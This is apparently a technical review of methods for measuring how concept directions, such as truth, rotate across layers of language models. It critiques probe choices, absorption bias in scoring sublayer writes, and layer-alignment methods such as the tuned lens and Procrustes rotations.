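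Henry therefore also reports the largest change between neighbouring layers, which barely correlates with segment length (r = −0.07). Measured as 1 minus the absolute cosine, this change averages 0.380, equivalent to an angle of about 52 degrees. Noise tends to make the largest measured change exceed the true maximum, so this measure is biased too.

We can't find the angle between a concept's directions at the first and last layers by adding up the turns in between. If a direction turns by 10 degrees at each of 18 layers, always the same way in one plane, it ends up reversed, and the cosine between the first and last directions is −1. If each turn is instead towards a new perpendicular dimension, the cosine is 0.985 to the power of 18, or about 0.76. If the direction turns away and then comes all the way back, the cosine is 1.

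Some comparisons can't show any rotation. To test whether a direction settles after a segment, Henry compared the direction at the segment's last layer with the one at the next layer, and found a mean cosine of 0.906 over 1,091 segments. But 493 of those segments end at the model's last layer and have no next layer, so the calculation compares a direction with itself and returns exactly 1. Henry points this out and reports a mean of 0.828 for the other 598 segments.

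Henry takes the absolute value of every cosine, so a complete reversal counts as no rotation. He justifies this by saying that the sign of a mean difference depends only on which class we label as positive. That is true of a single direction, but the labels are the same at both layers, so the sign of the cosine between the two directions carries information. A cosine of −0.9 means that the old axis would rank the classes in reverse at the new layer, while +0.9 means that it would still rank them correctly. Keeping the signs could also lower Henry's mean, and could never raise it. For example, cosines of 0.3 and −0.3 average to 0, but their absolute values average to 0.3.

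Henry estimates each layer's direction separately, so the cosines don't show how the model changed the class difference from one layer to the next. A low cosine could mean that the model removed the old difference, or that it kept the old one and added a larger one, as in the earlier two-dimensional example.

### Classifier weights can turn when the concept doesn't

The directions discussed so far have all been differences of means. Many studies instead compare the weights of logistic regression or another classifier, and those weights can turn because of changes in the noise alone.

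*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two recording channels. The class means differ only in the first channel, but the optimal classifier gives the second twice as much weight. As in Marks and Tegmark's example, the classifier tilts away from the difference between the class means to cancel variation unrelated to the class.

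When both classes have the same bell-shaped noise, the optimal weights are

w = Σ⁻¹δ

where δ is the difference between the class means and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. Let δ be (2, 0) at two layers, and let both coordinates have a noise variance of 1. If the noise in the two coordinates is uncorrelated at the first layer, the optimal weights point along (1, 0). If the correlation is 0.8 at the second layer, they point along (1, −0.8). The weights have turned by 39 degrees, although the difference between the class means hasn't changed.

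A transfer test would not reveal the cause. The frozen probe has an AUC of 0.921 at both layers, while a refitted probe reaches 0.991 at the second because it can now use one coordinate to cancel noise in the other. We would see the same pattern if later sublayers had added to the class difference. If the noise went from correlated to uncorrelated instead, the frozen probe would score 0.865 and the refitted one 0.921, which looks as if the concept had partly turned. Comparing the mean differences shows that it did not turn in either case.

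We can also convert weights back into a direction that describes how the activations differ, which Haufe and colleagues call the activation pattern. For a single linear probe, we multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the activations. In the example, this turns (1, −0.8) back into (1, 0). *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) shows that when the labels are binary and we find the pattern by regressing activations on them, it reduces to the difference of means.

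How much this matters in language models varies. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained probes to predict which states from a model's written-out reasoning would produce a correct answer if copied into a prompt that asks for the answer directly. They built their directions from class averages instead of probe weights because a classifier's weights don't generally point along the difference between the classes, and they report that their own probes' weights didn't. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), by contrast, the directions from logistic regression and the difference of means nearly agreed for compassion, with average cosines of 0.98 and 0.99 across the layers of two models. For honesty, the averages were 0.94 and 0.80, with the lower figure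 from the model whose classes overlapped more. Class overlap usually changes with depth, so the gap between weights and mean differences probably does too, and a researcher who tracks weights across layers could mistake that change for rotation of the concept's direction.

The leading singular direction of the pair differences has a different weakness. It can switch abruptly from the concept to something else. Suppose the differences within pairs average (2, 0), with variances of 1 and 4 in the two coordinates. Their mean squares are 5 and 4, so the leading direction is (1, 0). If the average then shrinks to (1.5, 0), the mean squares become 3.25 and 4, and the leading direction jumps to (0, 1). The difference of means still points along (1, 0). In Henry's comparison of the two methods, the median cosine between their directions was about 0.99, but the cosine was below 0.90 in 26 of 204 cases.

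The difference of means is therefore the safest choice for measuring rotation, but it sometimes classifies much worse than logistic regression. On 102 combinations of model and concept, Henry found an average held-out AUC of 0.965 for the difference of means and 0.998 for logistic regression, and a minority of cases accounted for most of the gap. The difference of means also includes anything else that differs between the classes on average. If the positive passages are more formal than the negative ones, and formality becomes more prominent in later layers, the difference of means will turn towards formality even if the concept's own direction stays fixed. Researchers can fix this by matching the pairs better, but not by changing the probe's formula.

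### Angles depend on the inner product

A cosine also presupposes a way of multiplying two vectors to get a number, called an inner product. The usual one multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, so every coordinate counts equally. More generally, we can choose a matrix M and define

cos(u, v) = uᵀMv / √(uᵀMu × vᵀMv)

The usual cosine takes M to be the identity matrix. With this choice, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart. Multiplying the second coordinate by 3 first changes the angle to 72 degrees, and dividing it by 10 instead changes the angle to 6 degrees. Standardising each coordinate before fitting a probe also rescales the coordinates, so two papers can report different angles for the same activations.

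*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that the geometry given by the usual inner product depends on how we choose to describe the network. It proposes choosing an inner product that makes a set of basic directions perpendicular to one another. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues more broadly that anyone who claims a concept is linear should specify which changes to the activations change only the description of the network. A measured quantity that varies under those changes is a property of the description, not of the model. The permitted changes also depend on where in the network we read the activations.

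The usual cosine is partly justified in a transformer. Rotating the whole residual stream leaves the cosine unchanged, and many models divide the stream by its Euclidean length before each sublayer, so stretching individual coordinates can change the model's behavior. But neither fact establishes which differences in angle matter to later computation.

Park and colleagues define concept directions relative to a suitable inner product. In *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) suggest that the suitable inner product may differ with depth. They gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters questions such as which month comes four months after May. Changing the representation of the starting month affected the answer mostly when the change was made in the first two-thirds of the layers, while changing the last token's representation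 of the answer worked mostly in the final third. This is evidence that earlier and later layers play different roles, but Haim and McNamee did not measure a separate inner product for each depth. There is also little theory to settle the question. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that existing theory explains linear structure in the final layer, although experiments tend to find it more strongly in intermediate layers.

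If the right inner product changes with depth, the cosine between an early and a late direction has no obvious meaning until we align the two layers by specifying how their coordinates correspond.

The choice of inner product is clear when we want to know how much of the class separation at a new layer an old probe still captures. If we set M to the noise covariance Σ at the new layer, the cosine between the old weights and the new optimal weights is exactly the fraction of the new probe's d-prime that the old probe keeps. In the example with correlated noise, the usual cosine between (1, 0) and (1, −0.8) is 0.78, but the cosine under Σ is 0.6, which equals the old probe's d-prime of 2 divided by the new probe's 3.33.

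With 500 passages and 1,536 dimensions, we can't estimate Σ accurately enough to use this formula directly. It is easier to divide the frozen probe's held-out d-prime by the refitted probe's, as before.

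## When the fitted axis contains the component it is used to measure

Frozen and refitted probes both score the whole residual stream. Researchers also use an axis to score what a single sublayer writes to the stream, to find out which parts of a model build a concept and which remove it. Absorption can distort these scores and even change their sign, because the stream after a block already includes everything the block wrote.

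An axis can be fitted just before or just after a block's FFN adds its write to the stream. A pre frame is an axis fitted on h(b − 1) + a(b), the stream before the write, and a post frame is one fitted on h(b), the stream after it. The two sets of fitting data differ only by the FFN write, so if the write scores differently along the two axes, the difference comes from including the write in the fitting data.

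### How a write pulls the axis towards itself

Suppose that we fit the axis with the difference of class means. Let δ be the average true state minus the average false state just before the FFN adds its write, and let f be the same difference for the write itself. The pre frame points along δ, so the write's score is

f · δ / |δ|

Once the FFN has added its write, the class difference is δ + f. The post frame points along this sum, and the score becomes

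f · (δ + f) / |δ + f| = (f · δ + |f|²) / |δ + f|

The new term, |f|², comes from measuring the write against itself, so it is never negative. The post-frame score is positive whenever |f|² is larger than −f · δ, so a write that opposes the earlier state can still score positive if it is large enough.

If the earlier class difference is (2, 0) and the FFN write is (−0.5, 1.2), the write scores −0.5 in the pre frame because it points partly against the direction that separated the classes before the write. Adding the write changes the difference to (1.5, 1.2), which has a length of 1.92, and turns the axis 39 degrees towards the write. The write's dot product with the new difference is its squared length, 1.69, plus its dot product with the earlier difference, −1. Dividing the total, 0.69, by 1.92 gives a post-frame score of +0.36, so the score changes from negative to positive.

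Here are the scores of several possible writes, all with the same earlier difference of (2, 0):

| FFN write | Score under pre frame | Score under post frame | Length of class difference after the write |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | +0.50 | +0.50 | 2.50 |
| (0, 1.2) | 0 | +0.62 | 2.33 |
| (−0.5, 1.2) | −0.50 | +0.36 | 1.92 |
| (−0.5, 2) | −0.50 | +1.30 | 2.50 |
| (−0.5, 0) | −0.50 | −0.50 | 1.50 |

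The frames agree when the write lies along the existing axis. A write of (0, 1.2) is perpendicular to the earlier difference but still has a post-frame score of +0.62. The write (−0.5, 1.2) also gets a positive score, even though it brings the class means closer together. The score of a write f is positive whenever |f|² exceeds its opposition (the negative of its dot product with the earlier difference), but f lengthens the class difference only if |f|² is more than twice its opposition.

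An FFN can make the concept easier to read even when its pre-frame score is negative. For example, the write (−0.5, 2) scores −0.5 but increases the distance between the class means from 2 to 2.5. If the noise is equal in all directions, a refitted probe would read the concept better than before.

Absorption raises the scores of large writes most, because the extra term is a squared length. Two writes perpendicular to the earlier difference, with lengths of 0.5 and 2, would have post-frame scores of +0.12 and +1.41. If we rank sublayers by their scores along an axis that contains their writes, those with large writes will tend to rank highest, even when their writes barely align with the earlier direction.

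For a difference-of-means axis, the post-frame score correctly measures how much a write contributes to the class separation after the block, because the scores of the starting vector and of every write so far add up to the length of the class difference at that layer. In the worked example, the earlier state contributes 1.56 and the FFN write contributes 0.36, for a total of 1.92. The +0.36 does not show that the FFN strengthened a direction that existed before the block.

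Comparing this score with the next block's is also misleading. The writes that went into the axis must have positive scores on average (unless the starting vector supplies the whole difference), but later writes need not. For example, suppose every FFN removes 0.5 along the current class difference and adds 1.2 in a perpendicular direction, while attention adds nothing. If the class difference starts at (2, 0) and we fit an axis after the first block, the first write scores +0.36 and the second −0.50. If we fit it after the second block, the second write scores +0.39 and the third −0.50. In both cases the FFN's contribution to the concept seems to turn negative just after the fitting layer, although every FFN does the same thing.

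### Why held-out sentences do not help

Held-out sentences do remove a related problem, which is that noise in the pairs used to fit the axis can raise a write's score. Suppose a write has no true class difference, but its difference between the two sentences of a pair varies with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 1,536 dimensions. Averaged over 200 pairs, this noise has an expected squared length of 1,536 / 200, or about 7.7. If the class difference before the write has length 2, the write would score about +2.2 on the pairs used to fit the axis. It would score about zero on new pairs, because their noise is independent of the noise in the axis.

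Absorption is different because it comes from a real difference between the classes in what the FFN writes. The FFN adds the same average difference to new sentences. The score of +0.36 in the worked example assumes we know the class means exactly, so more data wouldn't change it.

Other common checks miss the bias for the same reason, so a score inflated by absorption can easily pass them. Repeating the analysis with different splits shows how precisely we have measured the score. Randomly swapping the true and false labels within pairs tests whether the write differs between the classes along the axis.

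### The sign switch that followed the axis

Vicidomini's original result, the switch from positive to negative FFN scores just after the peak block, passed both tests. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average gap between true and false sentences was +0.730 at the peak and −0.691 one block later, with a standard deviation of 0.002 across five seeds. The p-value was 0.0099 for every model, the lowest possible with 100 random swaps.

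Vicidomini then objected that a switch always occurring one block after the fitting layer might come from the axis. To test this, he fitted pre and post frames at four places (p − 4, p − 2, p and p + 2, where p is the peak block) and scored every block's writes along each one. If the FFN changes its behavior after the peak, the switch should stay there whichever axis we use.

Before applying this test to the models, he tried it on synthetic data with known answers. In one case, all blocks shared a single truth axis and the planted write changed sign at a chosen block. The switch stayed at that block under every frame. He also planted a circular write, whose positive score came only from its presence in the fitting data, and a write that pointed along the existing axis. Under the pre frame, the circular write's score collapsed but the other write's score did not. In the table above, (0, 1.2)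 behaves like the circular write and (0.5, 0) behaves like the other.

The switch moved with the axis in every real model with ordinary dense FFNs in sequence after attention, wherever there was a clear truth direction to fit. We accidentally replicated this in a run on Qwen2.5-3B that used an axis from block 15 instead of the peak block, 16. The FFN write scored +0.541 at block 15 and −0.545 at block 16. The write at block 16 scores positively when the axis comes from block 16, so moving the fit by one block changes its sign.

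The pre frames showed why. The table gives d-prime for writes at the same block where the axis was fitted, in four of the models:

| Model | Block | FFN, post frame | FFN, pre frame | Attention, pre frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13 | +0.61 | −0.63 | +1.56 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15 (peak) | +0.57 | −0.41 | +1.31 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17 | +0.52 | −0.78 | +1.04 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 (peak) | +0.69 | −1.16 | +1.38 |
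| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | +0.73 | −0.46 | +1.40 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7 (peak) | +0.54 | −1.17 | +1.26 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9 | +0.19 | −0.82 | +0.82 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7 | +0.37 | −0.81 | +0.99 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9 (peak) | +0.49 | −1.43 | +1.63 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11 | +0.57 | −1.41 | +1.75 |

Removing the FFN write from the fitting data reverses the sign of its score in every row. In the synthetic test, the circular write's score only collapsed, because it reflected no real alignment. The FFN in these models writes against the existing truth direction, and the post frame hides this.

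The negative scores in the original result were sound. A post frame fitted after block 13 contains nothing from block 14, so it is a fair axis for block 14's write. We can therefore combine these next-block scores with the pre-frame scores to cover consecutive blocks. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the FFN scores at blocks 13 to 18 are −0.63, −0.79, −0.41, −0.82, −0.78 and −0.73. For Llama-3.2-3B, the scores at blocks 7 to 12 are −0.81, −0.42, −1.43, −1.25, −1.41 and −1.39. All of them are negative, so there is no switch in either model. The axes differ from block to block, so we should not read much into the differences in size.

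The pattern disappears where there is no clear truth direction. In Qwen2.5-3B, truth becomes readable abruptly, and two axes fitted before that point had cosines of 0.049 and 0.079 with the peak axis. At block 14, two blocks before the peak, the FFN's own-block d-prime was +0.06 under the post frame and −0.14 under the pre frame. These scores are a negative control, since held-out scores should be near zero when the classes barely differ.

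Vicidomini did not run permutation tests on the scores from these refitted frames, although he notes that the main scores are far larger than the null values for the same statistic. All the sentences came from CounterFact, with one template per type of fact, so the result may partly depend on their wording.

### Phi-2 and the mixture-of-experts models

Phi-2 runs attention and the FFN in parallel, so it never passes through the state h(b − 1) + a(b), although we can still calculate it. Vicidomini therefore predicted that Phi-2 would not show the pre-frame pattern.

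The prediction was wrong. Under pre frames at blocks 14, 16 and 18, the FFN had d-primes of −0.64, −0.71 and −0.70, compared with +1.14, +1.18 and +0.59 for attention. Phi-2 lacks the positive score under the post frame, where the FFN's own-block values were −0.08, −0.06 and 0.00.

Absorption still affects Phi-2. At block 16, including the write in the fitting data raised its score from −0.71 to −0.06, compared with a rise from −0.41 to +0.57 at the peak of Qwen2.5-1.5B. In the formula, the write's squared length in Phi-2 roughly cancels its opposition to the earlier state instead of exceeding it, so a researcher who looked only for a change of sign would miss the bias.

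The two Granite models are the mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few specialised FFNs called experts. Vicidomini expected them to behave like the dense models. Attention did, with pre-frame d-primes along the peak axis of +1.12 in the larger model and +1.14 in the smaller one. The FFN's d-prime was −0.58 in the smaller model, within the range of the dense models, but +0.47 in the larger one.

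The suggested explanation is that the router may send the true and false sentences of a pair to different experts, so the difference between their writes mixes two functions. That could move the score towards zero, but it wouldn't by itself make the score positive. The explanation is also untested, although Vicidomini points out that one could check how often the two sentences in a pair share experts. The larger model's score is also +0.47 under the post frame, which is odd because the two frames differ by about 0.2 at the neighbouring fitted blocks, so that entry is worth rechecking before anyone bases a theory on it.

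Some of the block numbers also need checking. The preprint gives the peak of Qwen2.5-1.5B as layer 16 in some tables and block 15 in others. Both can be right, because layer 0 is the starting vectors and blocks are numbered from 0, so the stream after block 15 is layer 16. But an off-by-one error in this experiment could put the FFN write back into a frame that is supposed to exclude it.

Two rows in the table of original results seem to contain such a slip. Phi-2 has a d-prime of −0.84 at the peak in that table, but in the table of refitted post frames it has −0.06 at the peak and −0.84 one block later. The larger Granite model has +0.11 at the peak and −0.15 at the next block in the original table, but +0.47 and +0.11 in the later one. Phi-2 is an exception to the original prediction in either case. If the later table is correct, the larger Granite model's d-prime doesn't switch sign at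 the predicted block, so the prediction held in twelve models instead of thirteen.

### The pre frame still contains attention's write

The pre frame solves the problem for the FFN but not for attention, because its fitting data, h(b − 1) + a(b), include the output of the same block's attention sublayer. The derivation above applies again, with attention's class difference in place of f and the difference after the previous block in place of δ. This bias may affect all of the attention scores in the table.

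A made-up block shows how much this could matter. The class difference after the previous block is (1, 0), attention writes (0, 1.5), and the FFN cancels half of that by writing (0, −0.75). Under the pre frame, attention scores +1.25 and the FFN scores −0.62. Along the axis from the previous block, both score zero. The opposite signs come entirely from a direction that attention introduced within the block.

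Vicidomini describes the attention and FFN scores at the peak as near mirror images under a clean frame, citing pairs such as +1.31 and −0.41 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and +1.63 and −1.43 for Llama-3.2-3B. These are scores for the same block the frame was fitted at, so the frame is clean for the FFN but not for attention. The preprint's general rule has the same flaw, since it treats a pre frame as free of both the attention and FFN writes at its own block.

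To compare the two writes within a block fairly, we need to score both on an axis from an earlier block. For the sublayers of block 15, for example, we could use the post frame of block 14. Vicidomini computed such scores and reports that attention is positive and the FFN negative nearly everywhere a truth axis exists, but the preprint shows them only in a plot. The next-block scores quoted earlier provide clean numbers for the FFN, but there are no matching numbers for attention. We therefore have reasonable evidence for the sign of attention's score, but we don't know how much of its size at the peak comes from absorption.

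Phi-2 makes one version of the made-up example less likely, the one in which the FFN's output depends on what attention writes in the same block. Phi-2's FFN reads the stream before attention adds to it, so its output can't depend on that write, yet the opposite signs still appear. Training could still have led the two sublayers to write in opposing directions, so this doesn't rule out the example altogether.

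### Does attention propagate truth while the FFN overwrites it?

Vicidomini uses these scores to propose an empirical law that attention propagates truth frames it did not write and the FFN opposes them. He also describes the FFN as overwriting the current frame with the material for the next.

The best-supported claim is that the FFN writes against the current truth direction. This holds under frames that exclude the FFN write, across several blocks and in every dense model for which the preprint tabulates them, as long as the truth direction is clear. Overwriting also requires the FFN to add a new direction. The change of sign between the two frames is good evidence that it does, because a write entirely along the old axis couldn't turn that axis. But overwriting also suggests a loss, which the signs can't establish. In the earlier table, writes of (−0.5, 1.2) and (−0.5, 2) get the same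 signs under both frames, although one brings the class means together and the other moves them apart. The preprint tests separately whether truth becomes less readable, by removing the FFN's writes and refitting the probe.

The claim about attention is weaker. An axis from an earlier block excludes the attention write we want to score, but it includes all the attention writes before it. If attention in neighbouring blocks gathers similar information from the same earlier words, the later write will score positively along a direction that the earlier writes created. Vicidomini acknowledges that earlier writes shape even the pre frame. It is therefore misleading to say that attention did not write the frame, even if the sublayer we are scoring didn't.

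Reading the residual stream at the final full stop makes this overlap almost unavoidable. Every sentence ends in the same full stop, and the FFN can't move information between tokens, so any difference between the classes at that position has to arrive through attention first. A positive score for attention is therefore much less surprising there than it would be at the position of the word itself.

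Propagation could also happen in two ways here. Attention might carry forward a truth signal that the model has already computed at another token, or it might keep bringing in facts about the subject and the final word, from which the model computes truth again. Both could give positive scores along the earlier axis, and telling them apart would require intervening on what attention reads.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) offers some outside support for the idea that attention helps create a truth direction. In its simplified model, a single attention layer with normalisation is enough to produce one. But the model's token vectors are perpendicular to one another by design, and a single layer can't show whether later attention preserves a direction formed in earlier layers.

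"Law" is a strong word for a pattern found in small models on one dataset, with an exception in a mixture-of-experts model. Vicidomini calls the reading a description of measured alignments and leaves the mechanism open. This more cautious description fits the data better, namely that the axis summarizes where the class difference lies at a given point in the model, and that this location changes as each sublayer adds its output.

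### Checking an axis for absorption

Before scoring a component, we should list everything that contributes to the states used to fit the axis. For an axis fitted on h(20), the list includes the starting vector and every attention and FFN write up to block 20. For an axis fitted on states averaged over several layers, it includes the writes from all of those layers, with earlier writes counted more often. If the component is on the list, its score measures its share of the final class difference, and we need another axis to test whether its write aligned with the direction that existed before it.

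We then fit the axis on a state that excludes the component. The pre frame is enough for scoring an FFN write on its own. For an attention write, or the write of a single attention head, h(b − 1) is the safe choice. It is also better for comparing attention with the FFN, since both scores then come from the same axis. Subtracting a component's write from a much later state does not remove its influence, because the writes of the sublayers in between depend on it. We should also check on held-out pairs that the chosen axis can detect the concept, since otherwise the signs of the scores may be noise.

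Even with a clean axis, we need to fit at more than one layer to tell a real change in a block from an effect of the axis. We can arrange the scores in a grid, with a row for each fitting layer and a column for each block whose write we score. A real change in what the FFN does at block 16 should appear in column 16 in every row with a usable axis. If the change instead moves one column to the right each time we fit one layer later, the axis is the more likely cause.

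Finally, we should run the whole analysis on data with a known answer. One way is to take recorded states, swap the labels at random within pairs to remove the real class difference, and plant a write by adding a chosen difference at some block and all later layers, because real writes stay in the stream. The planted cases should include a write along the existing direction, a perpendicular write, and a write that changes sign at a fixed block. We would also plant a perpendicular attention write to catch the problem with the pre frame. Its score should be close to zero, and a clearly positive score would mean that the axis still contains the write.

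## Comparing layers that may use different coordinates

Frozen probes and cosines between layers assume that a direction carries the same information at the two layers. If every concept's direction rotates in the same way between layers 10 and 20, a truth probe fitted at layer 10 will fail at layer 20 for a reason that isn't specific to truth.

One view is that all layers share a single space, because the skip connection carries each state forward unchanged while the sublayers add their outputs to it. Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a running sum, which implies that what a sublayer adds keeps its direction at every later layer. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) offer some support in *Transformer Dynamics*, where they found that individual entries of the stream stay strongly correlated from one layer to the next.

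The other view is that each layer has its own coordinate frame. Belrose and colleagues point out that the covariance of the activations drifts steadily with depth, even after they remove the outlier coordinates mentioned earlier, and often changes sharply at the last layer. The change at the start of a model can be more abrupt. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) reports that in GPT-2, run on random tokens, the starting vectors have cosine similarities near 0 with the states at every later layer.

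The GPT-2 result doesn't contradict the idea of a single space, though. States at layer 1 were about 11 times as long as the starting vectors. If the first block left the starting vector intact and added a long vector perpendicular to it, the cosine between the two states would be only 0.09. The skip connection keeps the old vector in the sum, but it doesn't ensure that the old vector is a large part of the sum or that later blocks keep using the same direction for the same concept.

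### Why each layer can't choose its own rotation

We can rotate the whole residual stream without changing the model's behavior, but the skip connections prevent us from choosing each layer's coordinates independently.

Let w(b) be the sum of the two writes in block b, so that h(b) = h(b − 1) + w(b), and let Q be a rotation. If we apply Q to every state and adjust the weights so that every write turns with it, the equation still holds:

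Qh(b) = Qh(b − 1) + Qw(b)

Now suppose that each layer has a different rotation, Q(b). The skip connection delivers Q(b − 1)h(b − 1), and the block has to turn this into Q(b)h(b). It must therefore add

Q(b)w(b) + [Q(b) − Q(b − 1)]h(b − 1)

The second term is an extra quantity that the sublayers have to compute from the incoming state, and it can be large. If the two rotations differ by 29 degrees in every direction, this term is half as long as the state. So if concept directions turn between layers, the sublayers have turned them, and the turn is a property of the model rather than of how we describe it.

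Separately trained models can use different coordinates. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares nine copies of Pythia-70M trained from different random seeds and finds that their residual streams differ by what looks like a random rotation. After correcting for the rotation, a dictionary of features learned on one copy explained 85% to 99% of the variance in another copy's activations. Without the correction, the dictionary did worse than predicting the average activation. Within one model, the coordinates may not be entirely arbitrary. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that individual coordinates carry more than their share of information in trained models, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that scales its updates separately for each coordinate.

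### Reading every layer through the output

One way to compare layers is to measure all of them against something fixed. The unembedding, the matrix W that converts the final state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, is the natural choice. The logit lens applies it to an intermediate state, as if all the later writes were zero:

LogitLens(h) = normalise(h) W

To compare a concept's direction at two layers, we can multiply each class difference by W and take the cosine between the two resulting lists of token scores. If we ignore the normalisation step, this is the general cosine from earlier with M = WWᵀ at every layer.

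Projecting each layer through the unembedding gives every layer the same frame, but it leaves out whatever doesn't affect the unembedding's output, which can be most of what a middle layer contains. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained small 12-layer GPT-2-style models and used the logit lens to measure the angle between each sublayer's output and the model's final prediction. Attention outputs were 75 to 96 degrees from the prediction at every depth. FFN outputs stayed near 85 degrees through most of the model and reached about 55 degrees only at the end. The layer at which the final prediction became the lens's top token and stayed there was 9.2 on average, but at 39% of token positions it was the last layer. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), which also measures states relative to the model's prediction, finds that on constrained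 prompts, the part of the stream that affects the unembedding's output has fewer than 20 effective dimensions out of thousands.

A concept that seems to appear late under the logit lens may have been present much earlier. The lens can also misrepresent the model's prediction. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average predictions differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the average predictions of the 160-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models, the smallest and largest they compared, differed by less than 0.01 bits.

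### Learning a map between layers

The tuned lens puts a learned translator in front of the unembedding:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + c)

Each layer has its own matrix A and constant vector c. Belrose and colleagues start A at the identity, which leaves the state unchanged, and train A and c on ordinary text to make the lens's predictions match the model's final ones as closely as possible. They use about 65 million tokens per layer and no concept labels.

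We can then compare a concept at two layers by translating both class differences into the final layer's coordinates. The constant c cancels when we subtract one class from the other, so a difference δ becomes Aδ. Probe weights need a different conversion. If a map doubles the second coordinate, the class difference (1, 1) becomes (1, 2), but the weights (1, 1) must become (1, 0.5) to give every state the same score as before. Using the same formula for both would show a rotation between layers that isn't there.

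The translators also need to preserve only what helps predict the next token, and they can shrink or discard everything else. They might therefore remove a concept that matters for a later sentence but not for the next token, even though a refitted probe could still detect it easily.

A more general problem is that a flexible map can create the agreement we are looking for. In a stream with 1,536 dimensions, A has about 2.4 million adjustable entries, so with only 500 labelled states it could send each state to any target we chose. Suppose that true and false sentences differ at layer 10 only in how common their words are, while layer 20 represents truth. A map trained to carry the labelled states from layer 10 to layer 20 would send word frequency onto truth, and we would wrongly conclude that layer 10 also represents truth, in different coordinates.

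Even a map fitted on plenty of ordinary text shows only that one layer's states predict the other's. Belrose and colleagues cite earlier work in which an affine map (a matrix plus a constant, like the translators) could join the first half of one trained network to the second half of another with little loss in performance. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* describes linear maps from a shallow language model to a deeper one, which worked best between layers at the same relative depth. The networks in both studies had separate residual streams, so a good linear fit between two layers can't be evidence that they share one.

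### Fitting a rotation

We can make the map less flexible by allowing only rotations and reflections, which preserve all lengths and angles. Finding the best one is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution:

1. Run ordinary text through the model and record the state of every token at both layers. Put the earlier states in the rows of a matrix X and the later ones in the same rows of Y.
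2. Subtract the average row from each matrix.
3. Compute XᵀY and its singular value decomposition, UΣVᵀ.
4. Take R = UVᵀ. Of all the permitted maps, this one makes XR as close as possible to Y in squared distance.

We then multiply the concept's direction at the earlier layer (written as a row) by R and take the cosine between the result and the concept's direction at the later layer. Suppose the stream turns by 90 degrees between the two layers, so R sends (1, 0) to (0, 1). If the concept's direction goes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the ordinary cosine is 0 and the aligned cosine is 1, so the concept turned with everything else. If its direction is (1, 0) at both layers, the ordinary cosine is 1 and the aligned cosine is 0, so the concept's direction stayed fixed while the other content turned, which the ordinary cosine alone would not show.

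The rotation between layers has to be fitted to activations on ordinary tokens, rather than to the concept directions being compared. Any direction can be rotated exactly onto any other, so a rotation fitted to a single concept always gives perfect agreement. Fitting it to ten concepts doesn't help if their directions are roughly perpendicular to one another at both layers, because a rotation can closely align any two such sets.

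Fitting the rotation also takes many tokens, because with too few, the fit can make unrelated states appear to agree. If both sets of states were unrelated random vectors that vary equally in every direction, fitting on 500 vectors in 1,536 dimensions would give an overall cosine of about 0.9 between XR and Y. Ten vectors per dimension would still give about 0.26, and 325 per dimension about 0.05. On new vectors the cosine would be close to zero in every case, so we should test the rotation on text we didn't use to fit it. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, which changes these numbers. We can measure the right baseline by shuffling the rows of Y, so that each token is paired with a different one, and refitting.

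We also need to compare the aligned cosine with the cosine before rotation. If a concept's direction already has a cosine of 0.9 with its direction one layer later, an aligned cosine of 0.92 is little evidence of a shared rotation. Finally, the fit depends mostly on directions in which states vary a lot. R may be close to arbitrary along directions in which they vary little, so a good overall fit doesn't guarantee that R is right for a particular concept.

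### A turn of 29 degrees per layer

Oskin fitted such a rotation to about 250,000 token states in 768 dimensions, without using the concepts, and tested it on a set of concept directions. These directions turned by about 29 degrees from one layer to the next. The rotation predicted their new positions with an R² of 0.93, compared with 0.76 for assuming that they had not moved. Across models, the rotation's R² ranged only from 0.933 to 0.938. A single rotation for each pair of neighbouring layers kept 98% to 99% of the agreement on separate inputs.

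From one layer to the next, R² is 0.76 if we assume fixed coordinates and 0.93 if we allow a shared rotation. If we read R² as a squared cosine, these values correspond to angles of about 29 and 15 degrees. The shared rotation therefore accounts for roughly half of the angle, or about 70% of the error left by assuming fixed coordinates. Some of the remaining 15 degrees may be noise in the concept directions. Assuming fixed coordinates works fairly well over a single layer but much less well over several. If each layer turned a direction by 29 degrees into new dimensions, its cosine with the original direction would be 0.51 after five layers and 0.26 after ten.

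Oskin also fitted rotations to whole states over longer spans, and here the results look very different:

| What the rotation has to reproduce | Layers | R² of the rotation | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept directions | One layer to the next | 0.93 | R² of 0.76 with no movement |
| Whole states | 1 to 6 | 0.33 | 81% of the resulting state is new content |
| Whole states | 8 to 11 | 0.38 | 64% of the resulting state is new content |

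Oskin defines new content as the part of the later state that is perpendicular to the rotated earlier state. States also became 1.74 times as long between layers 8 and 11, which a rotation can't cause. He concludes that the model produces its answer from new content in the last layers instead of rotating existing content towards the output, and even that the network doesn't perform rotations. This seems to contradict the 29-degree turn.

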